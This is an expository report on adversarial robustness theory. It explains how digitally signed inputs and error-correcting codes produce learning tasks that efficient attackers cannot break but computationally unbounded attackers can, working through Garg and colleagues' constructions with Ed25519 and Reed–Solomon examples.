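# Signed data and adversarial robustness: tasks that only a computationally unbounded attacker can break

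## Background: classifiers, attackers and digital signatures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Many classifiers lack it. Deep neural networks in particular often switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a change too slight for a person to notice. Most theoretical work covers only whether a damaging change exists, not how much computation an attacker would need to find it.

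A smaller body of work starts from the difficulty of that search. Its main examples are learning tasks in which every input carries a digital signature, which lets anyone check that the input came unaltered from its claimed sender. An attacker with unlimited computing power can produce a valid signature for an altered input, but one with realistic computing power cannot. Garg, Jha and colleagues built such tasks in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2020; preprint 2019). They also gave formal definitions for comparing the two attackers, drawing on machine learning and cryptography.

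### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier is a function h that takes an instance x (the whole input) and returns a label from a fixed list. A learning algorithm, or learner, produces h from training examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an instance and its correct label. These pairs are drawn independently from a probability distribution D. The risk of h is Pr[h(x) ≠ y], the probability that h errs on a new pair (x, y) drawn from D.

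In a set of three-by-three black-and-white images, each written row by row as nine bits, half show a vertical bar, 010010010, and half show a horizontal bar, 000111000. Suppose training yields a classifier that uses only the second bit and outputs "vertical" when it is 1 and "horizontal" when it is 0. Its risk is zero. But an attacker can flip the second bit of a vertical bar to get 000010010, which a person would still read as most of a vertical bar but the classifier labels "horizontal". The altered string is an adversarial example, an instance close to a genuine one that the classifier gets wrong.

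The Hamming distance HD(x, x′) measures how close two strings of equal length are by counting the positions in which they differ. The attack above covers a distance of 1. The perturbation budget b is the greatest distance the attacker may cover. With b = 1, the attacker defeats the second-bit classifier on every image. The same attacker fails against a classifier that compares the input with both patterns and returns the label of the nearer one. The two patterns differ in four positions, so a pattern with one flipped bit is still nearer to its original than to the other pattern. Two flips can produce a tie, and three can produce an error. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify both the classifier and the budget.

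### Efficient and unbounded attackers

Only 46 strings are within two bit flips of a nine-bit image, counting the image itself, so an attacker can try them all. For a 1,000-bit instance and up to 20 flips, there are more than 10⁴¹ strings, which is too many to try, so the attacker needs another method.

In complexity theory, a computation counts as feasible if it runs in polynomial time and infeasible if it doesn't. An efficient attacker is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the instance size n, such as n² or n⁵. (Garg and colleagues instead define efficiency using circuits, which are networks of logic gates, of polynomial size.) An unbounded attacker has no limit on computation but must keep to the same perturbation budget. Nobody has a machine that can do this, but the concept is useful for asking whether a damaging perturbation exists, because an attacker with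 unlimited time will find one if there is one.

Cryptographic guarantees against efficient attackers nearly always leave a negligible chance of failure, because an attacker might guess correctly. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the size of robust models, gives the standard definition: a function ε(λ) is negligible if, for every polynomial p, ε(λ) < 1/p(λ) for all sufficiently large λ. Here λ is the security parameter, a number that sets the length of the keys. The function 2^(−λ) is negligible because it eventually drops below the inverse of any polynomial. It drops below λ^(−10), for example, from λ = 59 onward. The function λ^(−10) is small but not negligible. The definition suits efficient attackers because if one attempt succeeds with negligible probability, polynomially many attempts together still succeed only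 with negligible probability.

This notion is asymptotic, though, so it gives no guarantee for any single key length. An attacker whose running time is a very large polynomial may be effectively unbounded when λ is small.

### Signatures and forgery

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms.

- Key generation takes the security parameter and returns two keys: a signing key sk, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which is public.
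- Sign takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ, a string of bits.
- Verify takes vk, a message and a candidate signature, and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

Honest signatures must always pass: for every message m, Verify accepts Sign(sk, m) under the matching vk. Cryptographers call this completeness or correctness.

The security requirement is unforgeability, which comes in several strengths. For one-time unforgeability, the attacker receives vk, chooses a message m, and receives a genuine signature on it. The attacker then outputs a pair (m′, σ′) and succeeds if m′ ≠ m and Verify accepts the pair. The scheme is one-time unforgeable if every efficient attacker succeeds with only negligible probability. Garg and colleagues' 2022 paper uses a weaker version, in which m does not depend on vk.

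Unforgeability under chosen messages is stronger. The attacker may ask for signatures on as many messages as time allows, choosing each one based on the signatures already received, and must then produce a valid signature on a message not already signed. This is the usual standard for a key that signs many documents, but a key that signs only one message needs only the one-time version.

In each version, a forgery is a valid signature on a *new* message, so a second valid signature on a message that the key's owner has already signed does not count. This convention is right for classification because changing only the signature leaves the signed content unchanged.

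Signature schemes of this kind exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. However, no scheme is unforgeable against an unbounded attacker, who can forge a signature on any message m′ without learning sk. Since vk is public, the attacker can run Verify on m′ with every string of signature length until one passes. Completeness guarantees that at least one will, because the strings include the signature that the owner of sk would have produced.

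For signatures of ℓ bits, this exhaustive search has 2^ℓ candidates, or about 10⁷⁷ for ℓ = 256. Signatures can be much shorter than that relative to the keys and still be infeasible for an efficient attacker to find, but they cannot be arbitrarily short. If ℓ were only c·log₂ λ for some constant c, there would be λ^c candidates, a polynomial number, and an efficient attacker could try them all. With ℓ = (log₂ λ)², there are λ^(log₂ λ) candidates, which grows faster than any polynomial. Length also matters when an attacker has a perturbation budget, because replacing a signature takes at most ℓ bit flips. An unbounded attacker can therefore replace the whole signature if it is short enough to fit within the budget.

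### Unique decoding

A signature reveals tampering but does not undo it, so the constructions use an error-correcting code for strings that must survive an attack intact, such as a verification key included in the instance.

A code consists of two algorithms. Encode turns a string m into a longer string c, the codeword, and Decode turns c back into m. The code rate is the length of m divided by the length of c. The error rate β is the fraction of c that can change without affecting decoding, so Decode(c′) = m whenever c′ differs from c in at most β·|c| positions. A code with rate 1/4 and error rate 1/20 would turn a 256-bit key into 1,024 bits and recover the key after up to 51 bit flips.

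The two bar patterns already work this way. Any two codewords are far enough apart that a string within the permitted distance of one cannot be within that distance of the other, so decoding has a unique answer. In general, if every two codewords differ in at least d positions, unique decoding is guaranteed after up to (d − 1)/2 changes, rounded down, but not after more.

An error-correcting code protects against any attacker who stays within the permitted number of flips, regardless of computing power. Signatures fail against an unbounded attacker, and the constructions depend on having both kinds of tool.

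### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security by a game between an attacker and a challenger, an imaginary referee who follows fixed rules. Garg and colleagues define robust learning by such a game too. The game has a learner L, a distribution D and a budget b, and runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a set of training examples from D, runs L on them and obtains a classifier h.
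2. The challenger draws one fresh test example (x, y) from D and hands it to the attacker, label included.
3. The attacker outputs an instance x′. Before doing so, the attacker may submit instances to h and read off the answers, and may draw further examples from D.
4. The challenger decides the outcome. If x′ = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker wins when all three of these conditions hold: HD(x, x′) ≤ b, h(x′) ≠ y, and h(x′) ≠ ⋆.

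The attacker in step 3 has black-box access, which means it can query h but not inspect its inner workings. In a stricter variant of the game, the attacker also gets the full description of h. The second condition in step 4 compares the classifier's answer with y, the label of the original instance. Other authors use the true label of x′ instead, which can give different results when a perturbation changes the right answer.

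Ordinary classifiers must return a label, but Garg and colleagues also allow a classifier to reject an instance by outputting ⋆, which means that the instance looks tampered with or does not belong to the distribution. Under the third condition, an attacker whose altered instance produces ⋆ has lost, because the classifier has caught the tampering. This rule favors the defender, since anyone can make a signature-checking classifier refuse to answer by flipping a bit of the signature, and the game does not count that as harm. Refusals may be acceptable in a mail filter, but not in a car that has to classify a traffic sign in real time.

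The concession also explains why the unperturbed case has its own rule. A classifier that returns ⋆ on every input has an ordinary risk of 1, since ⋆ is never the correct label. If the three conditions applied to every x′, no attacker could beat this classifier, and its risk under attack would be 0, lower than its risk with no attacker. The separate rule for x′ = x prevents this by letting an attacker who leaves the test instance unchanged win whenever the classifier errs on it, including by returning ⋆. A classifier may still return ⋆ on a few genuine instances, but each one adds to its risk.

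### Two kinds of risk

The adversarial risk of a learner against a class of attackers is the highest probability (strictly, the supremum) with which any attacker in the class wins the game. The definition also covers a fixed classifier, treated as a learner that always outputs that classifier.

Information-theoretic risk at budget b is the adversarial risk against all attackers who stay within the budget, whatever their computing power. An unbounded attacker finds a winning x′ whenever one exists, so for a fixed classifier this risk is the probability that a random test example has a winning x′ within distance b.

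Computational risk restricts the class of attackers to efficient ones. A learner has computational risk at most R if, for every polynomial s, attackers of size at most s(n) win with probability at most R(n) + negl(n), where negl is some negligible function. The extra term accounts for lucky guesses and for what a large attacker can do when the keys are short. For a system with fixed key lengths, one can drop this term and instead bound the success probability of attackers up to a stated size.

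Ordinary risk is at most computational risk (up to the negligible term), because doing nothing is an efficient attack. Computational risk is at most information-theoretic risk, because every efficient attacker also belongs to the unbounded class. A separation is a task or classifier for which computational and information-theoretic risk are far apart at the same budget. The second-bit classifier has ordinary risk 0 and information-theoretic risk 1 at b = 1, but it does not give a separation because anyone can find the bit to flip, so its computational risk is also 1. A separation requires that damaging perturbations exist but that no efficient attacker can find them.

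Claims about computational risk can be refuted in practice if the learner is efficient and an efficient program can draw examples from D. The challenger's whole part in the game then runs in polynomial time, so someone who claims to have broken a classifier can demonstrate this by playing the game repeatedly and winning noticeably more often than R allows.

### The question in 2018 and 2019

Cryptography has long relied on attackers having limited computing power. Someone with unlimited power could break any method that encrypts long messages with a short key, but these methods are used everywhere because no such person exists. Garg and colleagues credit the machine-learning researcher Aleksander Madry and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser with asking, in talks in August 2018, whether adversarial robustness could benefit from the same assumption.

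For several standard distributions, including uniformly random n-bit strings, theorists had shown that a classifier with even a modest error rate has adversarial examples at a distance of about √n from almost every instance. These theorems prove that the examples exist without showing how to find them quickly, so researchers could still hope that attackers with limited computing power would fail to find them.

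Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that limiting the attacker's computing power gives little protection for some tasks. They considered product distributions, in which each part of an instance is random independently of the others, and classifiers that already err with some constant probability. For these they constructed a polynomial-time attacker that changes on the order of √n of an instance's n parts and causes an error with probability close to 1. Their theorem does not cover distributions whose parts depend on one another, such as messages followed by their signatures, where each signature depends strongly on its message.

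*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers computational limits on the defender. It describes tasks for which a robust classifier exists and the training data suffice to identify it, yet no efficient learner can find it within the statistical query model, a restricted but powerful model of computation. Garg and colleagues asked whether there is any learning task on which limits on the attacker's computation instead allow robustness that would otherwise be impossible.

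## Proof by construction: one signed bit

The simplest separation is a task in which the signer signs a single bit and that bit is the label, so anyone can read the label directly from the instance. In their 2022 paper, Garg and colleagues use this task to recall the idea behind their 2020 constructions before they build larger tasks.

### The task and its classifier

The following procedure draws one labeled example.

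1. Run key generation to obtain a new pair of keys (vk, sk).
2. Toss a fair coin to obtain a bit b, either 0 or 1. (From here on, b is the signed bit and not the budget.)
3. Compute the signature σ = Sign(sk, b).
4. Encode vk with an error-correcting code to obtain [vk]. Output the instance ([vk], b, σ) with the label b, and discard sk.

Every example has its own key pair, so anyone can draw further examples without knowing anyone else's secret.

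The classifier first decodes [vk] to recover the verification key, then runs Verify on b and σ under that key. It outputs b if the signature passes, and the rejection symbol ⋆ if the signature fails or the decoder cannot recover a key. The classifier needs no training data, because each instance carries the key. Its risk on unaltered instances is 0, since honest signatures always pass.

A classifier that ignores the signature and copies b also has a risk of 0. But an attacker can defeat it on every instance by flipping b, which uses one bit of the budget and almost no computation. A classifier that checks the signature can detect this flip.

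### Why efficient attackers fail

Suppose the code corrects up to t changes and the attacker's budget is at most t. The attacker receives x = ([vk], b, σ) and returns x′ = (c′, b′, σ′). Since c′ differs from [vk] in at most t positions, the classifier recovers vk from c′.

The attacker can win only if the classifier outputs 1 − b, because the answer b is correct and ⋆ counts as a loss for the attacker. It does so only if b′ = 1 − b and σ′ is a valid signature on 1 − b under vk. The holder of sk signed only b, so this σ′ is a forgery.

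The last step of the proof turns any successful attacker on the classifier into a successful signature forger. The forger receives a verification key vk and a genuine signature σ on a message m, which is 0 or 1. It then does the following.

1. It encodes vk and assembles the instance ([vk], m, σ), which looks exactly like a test example with label m.
2. It runs the attacker on this instance. If the attacker queries the classifier, the forger computes the answers itself, because the classifier contains no secret. If the attacker asks for more examples, the forger draws them with new keys.
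3. It takes the attacker's output (c′, b′, σ′) and submits σ′ as a signature on 1 − m.

Whenever the attacker wins, the forger has produced a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. If the attacker wins with probability p₀ on instances labeled 0 and p₁ on instances labeled 1, the forger succeeds with at least those probabilities for m = 0 and m = 1. Unforgeability makes both probabilities negligible. The attacker's overall probability of winning, (p₀ + p₁)/2, is therefore also negligible, so the classifier's computational risk is 0 up to a negligible term.

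The forger does little work beyond running the attacker once, and it succeeds at least as often as the attacker does. Garg and colleagues prove computational robustness in the same way for the larger constructions in their 2020 paper.

Weak one-time unforgeability is enough for this proof because the coin toss that chooses the message does not depend on the key. Seeing the classifier's full description does not help the attacker, since the description consists of public algorithms for decoding and verification.

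### Why unbounded attackers defeat every classifier

An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature on 1 − b by exhaustive search. If signatures have ℓ bits, replacing σ with this signature and flipping b changes at most ℓ + 1 bits, and the classifier above then outputs the wrong bit. Garg and colleagues describe this attack.

Another classifier might still resist the attack, because Verify may accept signatures that Sign never produces. For example, if Sign only produced signatures beginning with 0 but Verify also accepted some beginning with 1, a stricter classifier could reject those beginning with 1. The attack might then fail if the attacker used the first signature they found that Verify accepts.

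The attacker can avoid this by drawing the forgery from the same distribution as honest signatures. Garg and colleagues give the attack on the verifying classifier but not a bound for all classifiers, so the short proof below is this report's own.

The key generation algorithm computes vk and sk from a string of random bits ρ. The attacker proceeds in four steps.

1. Decode [vk] to obtain vk.
2. Run key generation on every possible string ρ, and keep the strings that produce this vk.
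3. Pick one of those strings uniformly at random, and let sk′ be the signing key that it produces.
4. Compute σ′ = Sign(sk′, 1 − b), using new random bits if the signing algorithm needs any, and output x′ = ([vk], 1 − b, σ′).

The key sk′ may differ from the original sk, but the pair (vk, sk′) has the same joint distribution as (vk, sk). This is because the challenger chose ρ uniformly, so given vk, every string that produces vk is equally likely to be the one the challenger used, and the attacker picks uniformly from the same strings. Key generation does not depend on b, so when the original label is b, the forged instance x′ has exactly the distribution of an unaltered instance with label 1 − b.

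Now let h be any classifier. Write r₀ and r₁ for its error rates on unaltered instances labeled 0 and 1, so that its ordinary risk is r = (r₀ + r₁)/2. If the original label is 0, the forged instance looks to h like an ordinary instance labeled 1, and h outputs 1 with probability 1 − r₁. If the original label is 1, h outputs 0 with probability 1 − r₀. In both cases that output is a win for the attacker, because it is neither the original label nor ⋆. The two labels are equally likely, so

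Pr[attacker wins] = ½(1 − r₁) + ½(1 − r₀) = 1 − r.

An attacker who does not change the instance wins with probability r. For any budget of ℓ + 1 or more, the information-theoretic risk of h is therefore at least max(r, 1 − r), which is never below 1/2.

The proof holds for any h, whatever its size, running time or amount of training data. Even a classifier with unlimited computing power fails, because the two distributions are identical. The attacker needs no access to h, because the forgery is the same for every classifier.

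The attacker exploits the classifier's accuracy. A forged instance carries a valid signature on 1 − b, so an accurate classifier outputs 1 − b. The game counts this as an error because it uses corrupted-input success, which compares the output with the original label b. The table compares four classifiers at a budget of at least ℓ + 1 but no more than the code can correct, omitting negligible terms.

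| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Computational risk | Information-theoretic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the signature, then outputs b or ⋆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs b without checking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always outputs 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always outputs ⋆ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier that always outputs 0 reaches the lower bound of 1/2, so no higher bound holds for all classifiers. But this classifier ignores its input and is no more accurate than random guessing.

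Garg and colleagues (2020) note that a task on which every classifier is vulnerable looks impossible in natural settings. In image classification, people still recognize a slightly altered picture, so the rule they use to label pictures is a robust classifier, even if no one can write it down. The one-bit task has no such rule. For any key, an instance labeled 0 and an instance labeled 1 can differ in ℓ + 1 bits or fewer, so the two classes lie close together.

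The result also depends on b appearing nowhere else in the instance. One of the larger tasks in the 2022 paper includes a second, masked copy of b, which a classifier can read if it stores a long enough secret string. For that task, Garg and colleagues prove that unbounded attackers succeed only against models with few parameters. The one-bit task has no second copy, so using a larger model doesn't help.

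### An example with Ed25519

Suppose the signature scheme is Ed25519, which uses elliptic-curve arithmetic. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives it a 256-bit public key and a 512-bit signature. Flipping b and replacing the signature therefore takes at most 513 bit changes, so let the budget be 513.

Without an error-correcting code, an efficient attacker could succeed within this budget. The attacker could generate a new key pair, sign 1 − b with the new signing key, and overwrite the verification key, the bit and the signature. This would require no forgery, because the attacker would hold the new signing key. Two unrelated keys differ in about half of their 256 bits and two unrelated signatures in about half of their 512, so the replacement would usually take around 384 flips.

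The code must therefore recover the verification key after 513 flips. A Reed–Solomon code does this with far fewer bits than the 262,912 needed to store 1,027 copies of the key and take a majority vote on each bit. It works with symbols, which are blocks of bits treated as elements of a finite field (a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

With 16-bit symbols, the field has 65,536 elements and the key becomes 16 symbols, m₁ to m₁₆. The encoder uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial,

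f(x) = m₁ + m₂x + … + m₁₆x¹⁵,

and outputs the values of f at 1,042 different points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 15 agree at no more than 15 points, so any two codewords differ in at least 1,027 symbols. This allows unique decoding after up to (1,027 − 1)/2 = 513 symbol errors, and Garg and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can perform it. One bit flip damages at most one symbol, so 513 flips never exceed what the code can correct.

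The encoded key takes 1,042 × 16 = 16,672 bits. With the signed bit and the signature, the instance is 1 + 512 + 16,672 = 17,185 bits long. The budget is about 3% of that length. Nearly all of the instance's bits protect the key.

An efficient attacker within this budget has to forge an Ed25519 signature. The scheme is designed to provide about 128 bits of security, so an attack should take on the order of 2¹²⁸ operations. This estimate applies to one key length, so it replaces the asymptotic guarantee in the proof. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017) warn in the scheme's technical specification, *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. Someone with such a machine could defeat the classifier without unlimited computing power.

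In Ed25519, a private key is a string of 256 random bits. Key generation hashes it with SHA-512, computes a secret number from half of the result and derives the public key from that number. The unbounded attacker repeats this calculation for all 2²⁵⁶ private keys and keeps those that produce vk. The specification fixes five bits of the secret number, which leaves 2²⁵¹ possible values. If SHA-512 spreads its outputs evenly, each possible public key therefore comes from about 32 private keys.

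These 32 or so keys share the same secret number, but they generally produce different signatures on the same message because the signing algorithm also uses the other half of the hash, which varies from key to key. Picking one of the matching keys at random, as the proof requires, gives the forged signature the same distribution as an honest one.

In practice the forgery takes at most 510 flips rather than 513. Josefsson and Liusvaara specify that the three most significant bits of every signature's final byte are zero, so at most 509 signature bits can change. If those 509 bits behave like random ones, the average total is about 256 flips.

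An unbounded attacker who only wants to beat the signature-checking classifier can flip far fewer bits. NIST specifies deterministic signing, so each private key produces one signature per message, but the verification equation accepts about 2²⁵² signatures on any given message. If those signatures are distributed like random strings, the nearest one is, by a rough count, around 60 flips from the original. But a signature chosen for being close is not distributed like an honest one, so the proof that every classifier fails does not apply to it.

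Lengthening the code makes the gap between the two attackers much wider. With 16-bit symbols, a Reed–Solomon codeword can have up to 65,536 symbols, which is enough to correct 32,760 errors. The instance grows to 1,049,089 bits. An efficient attacker then fails even if it can change 32,760 bits, or about 3% of the instance, while an unbounded attacker still needs to change at most 513, or about 0.05%.

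## Proof by construction: adding signatures to an existing task

The main theorem of Garg and colleagues applies to any classification task with a classifier that small changes can fool. They sign every instance of the task. On the resulting task, an efficient attacker gains almost nothing from those small changes, while an unbounded attacker can still exploit them. The one-bit task is the smallest case. There the existing task is to copy a visible bit, so there is nothing to learn, and one flip fools the classifier.

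### The construction

Let Q be a task whose instances x are strings of d bits, with examples (x, y) drawn from a distribution D. Let h be a classifier for Q with ordinary risk α. The classifier could be a trained neural network or a hand-written rule, since the construction only uses its outputs.

The construction also uses a signature scheme with ℓ-bit signatures and an error-correcting code that encodes a verification key as an n-bit codeword. The decoder recovers the key if at most er·n bits of the codeword are flipped, where the error rate er is a constant such as 1/20. The following procedure draws one example of the new task.

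1. Draw (x, y) from D.
2. Run key generation to obtain a new pair of keys (vk, sk).
3. Compute the signature σ = Sign(sk, x).
4. Encode vk to obtain [vk]. Output the instance (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y, and discard sk.

The signature covers x but not y, so whoever signs an instance doesn't need to know its correct label.

The new classifier, hₙ, decodes [vk] and runs Verify on x and σ under the recovered key. It outputs h(x) if the signature passes and the rejection symbol ⋆ if it fails. This does not require retraining h. The construction is numbered 7 in the 2019 preprint and 5 in the version that Garg and colleagues published in 2020. Q stays fixed as n grows, while the keys get longer and harder to attack.

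### Two budgets

The accompanying theorem (Theorem 8 in the preprint) gives one bound for each kind of attacker.

- Against efficient attackers who may flip up to er·n bits, hₙ has computational risk at most α, plus a negligible term.
- Against unbounded attackers who may flip b + ℓ(n) bits, the risk of hₙ is at least the risk of h against unbounded attackers who may flip b bits.

Here b is again a number of flips, and ℓ(n) is the signature length for the key size that n allows. If 20 flips can fool h on 90% of instances, then 20 + ℓ(n) flips can fool hₙ on at least 90% of them.

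The gap between the two budgets grows with n. The first is a fixed fraction of n. The second depends on b, which is constant, and on the length of the signatures, which grows only as a power of log n in the scheme Garg and colleagues choose. That scheme requires a stronger assumption than one-way functions alone. At any budget between the two, the same classifier has a computational risk of about α and an information-theoretic risk as high as the original weakness of h.

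### From attacker to forger

Honest signatures always pass, so on unaltered instances hₙ gives the same answers as h and has the same ordinary risk, α. An attacker can therefore win with probability α by doing nothing. The proof shows that efficient attackers cannot do noticeably better.

Suppose an efficient attacker receives (x, σ, [vk]) and y, and returns (x′, σ′, c′) after at most er·n flips. Even if all of those flips fall on the encoded key, c′ still decodes to vk, so the attacker has only two ways left to win.

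If x′ = x, the attacker has changed the signature, the encoded key or nothing. The classifier then outputs h(x) or ⋆, so the attacker can win only if h misclassifies x, which happens with probability at most α.

If x′ ≠ x, the attacker wins only if hₙ outputs a label, which requires σ′ to be a valid signature on x′ under vk. The holder of sk signed only x, so a winning (x′, σ′) is a forgery.

Adding the two cases gives

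Pr[attacker wins] ≤ α + Pr[the attacker's output contains a forgery].

To show that the last term is negligible, Garg and colleagues build a forger from the attacker, as in the one-bit task. This time the forger draws (x, y) from D, obtains a signature on x, runs the attacker on the assembled instance, and submits σ′ as a signature on x′. The forger succeeds whenever the second case occurs. It chooses x without using vk, so the weaker form of one-time unforgeability is again enough.

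One step takes more care than in the one-bit task, because the forger has to answer the attacker's queries to hₙ and supply any further examples it requests. The forger can do both in polynomial time if h is efficient and an efficient program can draw from D. For tasks whose examples don't come from such a program, such as those using photographs, Garg and colleagues assume that the signature scheme stays secure even when the forger has access to h and a supply of examples. This assumption is mild in practice, since it would be strange if photographs helped anyone forge a signature.

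Adding signatures does not correct the classifier's own mistakes. If h misclassifies an image, hₙ also misclassifies the signed version, because its signature is valid.

### The unbounded attack

An unbounded attacker with b + ℓ flips proceeds as follows.

1. Find the string x′ nearest to x for which h(x′) ≠ y.
2. Decode [vk], and try every string of ℓ bits until Verify accepts one as a signature on x′. Call it σ′.
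3. Output (x′, σ′, [vk]).

The signature passes verification, so hₙ outputs h(x′), which is wrong. If b bit flips can fool h on this instance, the attack changes at most b bits of x and at most ℓ bits of the signature.

The theorem holds even if adversarial examples for h are easy to find, because only the search for a signature has to be hard. For many classifiers, an efficient attacker can carry out the first step and find an x′ that fools h, but can't find a signature for it.

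A matching upper bound is easy to add. If an attacker has a budget B of at most er·n, the key decodes correctly and hₙ outputs either h(x′) or ⋆, where x′ is within B flips of x. So for B between ℓ and er·n,

risk of h at B − ℓ ≤ risk of hₙ at B ≤ risk of h at B,

where all three are information-theoretic risks. Since a forced rejection counts as a loss for the attacker, adding the signature never makes the classifier easier to attack within that budget.

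### A signed 28-by-28 image

For example, let x be a black-and-white image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, which has 784 bits. Suppose that h misclassifies 2% of clean images, and that an attacker with 20 bit flips can raise this to 90% (both rates are invented). An Ed25519 signature, as used in the one-bit example, has 512 bits, so the unbounded attacker's budget is 20 + 512 = 532 flips.

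The code has to recover the key after 532 flips. The earlier Reed–Solomon code with 16-bit symbols does this if the encoder evaluates the polynomial at 1,080 points instead of 1,042. Two codewords then differ in at least 1,080 − 15 = 1,065 symbols, so the code can correct up to (1,065 − 1)/2 = 532 errors. The encoded key takes 1,080 × 16 = 17,280 bits.

| Part of the instance | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|
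| Image | 784 | 4% |
| Signature | 512 | 3% |
| Encoded verification key | 17,280 | 93% |
| Total | 18,576 | 100% |

With 532 flips, an unbounded attacker makes hₙ err on at least 90% of the signed images. An efficient attacker with the same number of flips reaches an error rate of 2% plus the probability of forging an Ed25519 signature. On the unsigned images, an efficient attacker could reach 90% with 20 flips if the right pixels were easy to find.

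A budget of 532 flips is very large for an image of 784 pixels. If two digits together have at most 532 black pixels, an attacker can erase one and draw the other. The classifier rejects that image as well, because the new drawing has no signature. The second case of the proof doesn't require x′ to be close to x. Against efficient attackers, the limit on flips is needed only to protect the encoded key.

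The theorem gives no guarantee above 532 flips, and with enough flips an efficient attacker can win by substituting their own key. The codeword of an unrelated key differs from the original in nearly all 1,080 symbols, so the attacker must overwrite about 548 symbols to bring the stored codeword within 532 symbols of the new one. This takes around 3,500 flips if the attacker chooses the symbols that need the fewest changes, at six or seven bits each. The new signature and the altered pixels bring the total to about 3,800 flips, or a fifth of the instance.

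### The charge of artificiality

An obvious objection to the example is that the signature provides all the robustness and the learned model adds none. The bound for efficient attackers depends on h only through its ordinary risk. For any classifier that misreads 2% of clean images, the bound is 2%, whether the classifier fails after a single flip or withstands 100, although withstanding 100 raises the unbounded attacker's budget to 612. All the protection against efficient attackers comes from a check that runs before the model processes the image, and the same check would protect any other program that reads signed files.

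The construction also changes the task by adding a signature to the input. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary digit classification, where the input is 784 pixels with no signature.

Garg and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and accept that one might call the result ad hoc and irrelevant to practical problems such as image classification. Their main reply is that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness can play any positive role in robust learning. This reply works as a defense of their claim, because one example, even an artificial one, is enough to prove that limiting the attacker's computation helps on some task.

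They also suggest that the result may carry over to more natural tasks. There are exponentially many ways to tamper with a long input, so an unbounded search may find far more than a bounded one. This is weaker support, because the search space is just as large for the product distributions that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied, yet their attacker finds damaging changes in polynomial time. The search is hard in the signed task because signature schemes are designed to make it so, and no one has identified a comparable obstacle in ordinary photographs.

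Garg and colleagues also propose a variant of certified robustness. An ordinary certificate guarantees that no change within a given radius alters the answer, so it holds against unbounded attackers. Their certificates would hold only against efficient attackers but might cover a larger radius. The signed digits show how large the difference can be. By the rough count given earlier, some acceptable Ed25519 signature lies about 60 flips from the original, so on a typical image that 20 flips can cause to be misclassified, an ordinary certificate for hₙ could not extend much past 80 flips. The computational guarantee extends to 532 flips, but it depends on the signature, so the proposal would need another source of hardness to help with unsigned inputs.

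Garg and colleagues returned to the subject in 2022. They wrote that their new separations do not show the effect for all learning problems, that whether it occurs in real-world problems is an open question, and that most earlier separation results share this limit. Later work has continued to build tasks for the purpose. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves a different kind of separation, in the number of training examples. In its task, a correct answer must preserve a signature from the input and include a cryptographic proof of knowing enough different signatures.

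### Why the theorem covers one classifier

Theorem 8 shows that unbounded attackers defeat hₙ. It does not rule out another classifier for the same signed task that resists them, and such a classifier often exists.

In natural tasks, unlike the one-bit task, the true labeling rule is itself a robust classifier. Applied to a signed instance, the rule ignores σ and [vk], so if at most B flips cannot change the true label of x, the rule's information-theoretic risk at budget B is 0. It is therefore impossible to prove that unbounded attackers defeat every classifier on such a task. Garg and colleagues point out that one could avoid this obstacle by limiting the complexity of the learned model, which might exclude the true rule.

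Whether the obstacle applies depends on the size of x relative to the signature. In a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 532 flips change about 0.05% of the pixels, and a person would nearly always still recognize the picture. The same signature and encoded key would make up less than 2% of that instance, so the image's tiny share in the digit example comes from its small size. For the digits, 532 flips can turn one numeral into another, so no rule that looks only at the pixels can withstand them. With d + ℓ flips, which is 1,296 for the digits, the argument from the one-bit task applies directly, though the code would have to be longer to protect the key. An unbounded attacker can replace the whole image with a fresh one of a different digit and sign it. This defeats every accurate classifier, because each will give the new digit's label, but it is hardly a small perturbation.

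### Tasks that no efficient learner can learn robustly

For tasks with a robust true labeling, Garg and colleagues make a weaker claim that covers only the classifiers an efficient learner can produce. They call a task robust-hard at budget b if every polynomial-time learner has an information-theoretic risk of at least 1 − negl(n) on it. A robust-hard task may still have a robust classifier, but no efficient learner finds one.

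Their Corollary 9 applies the construction to such a task. Q must now grow with n, because the definition concerns polynomial-time learners. If Q is robust-hard at a budget b(n) that grows more slowly than n, then every polynomial-time learner for the signed version has an information-theoretic risk of at least 1 − negl(n) at budget b(n) + ℓ(n). But hₙ has a computational risk of at most α + negl(n) at a budget proportional to n.

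Garg and colleagues say that this follows from Theorem 8 and the definition, but the argument needs another step. Theorem 8 covers only the classifier that checks the signature and then applies h, and a learner might return a different one.

Let L be any efficient learner for the signed task. We can use L to build a learner for Q. This learner signs Q's training examples with new keys and runs L on them to get a classifier g. It then generates one more key pair and outputs a classifier that signs its own input with that pair before passing it to g. The learner is efficient and Q is robust-hard, so an unbounded attacker can fool the self-signing classifier on nearly every test example by changing at most b bits of x.

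The same attack works on g in the signed task. Given (x, σ, [vk]), the unbounded attacker picks a matching signing key at random as in the one-bit task, but only among keys that give x the signature σ. This assumes that signing is deterministic, as in Ed25519. The chosen key has the same distribution as the real one, so g is in the same situation as in the self-signing classifier. The attacker looks for an x′ within b flips of x that g misclassifies when x′ is signed with the chosen key. This succeeds as often as the attack on Q and uses at most ℓ additional flips.

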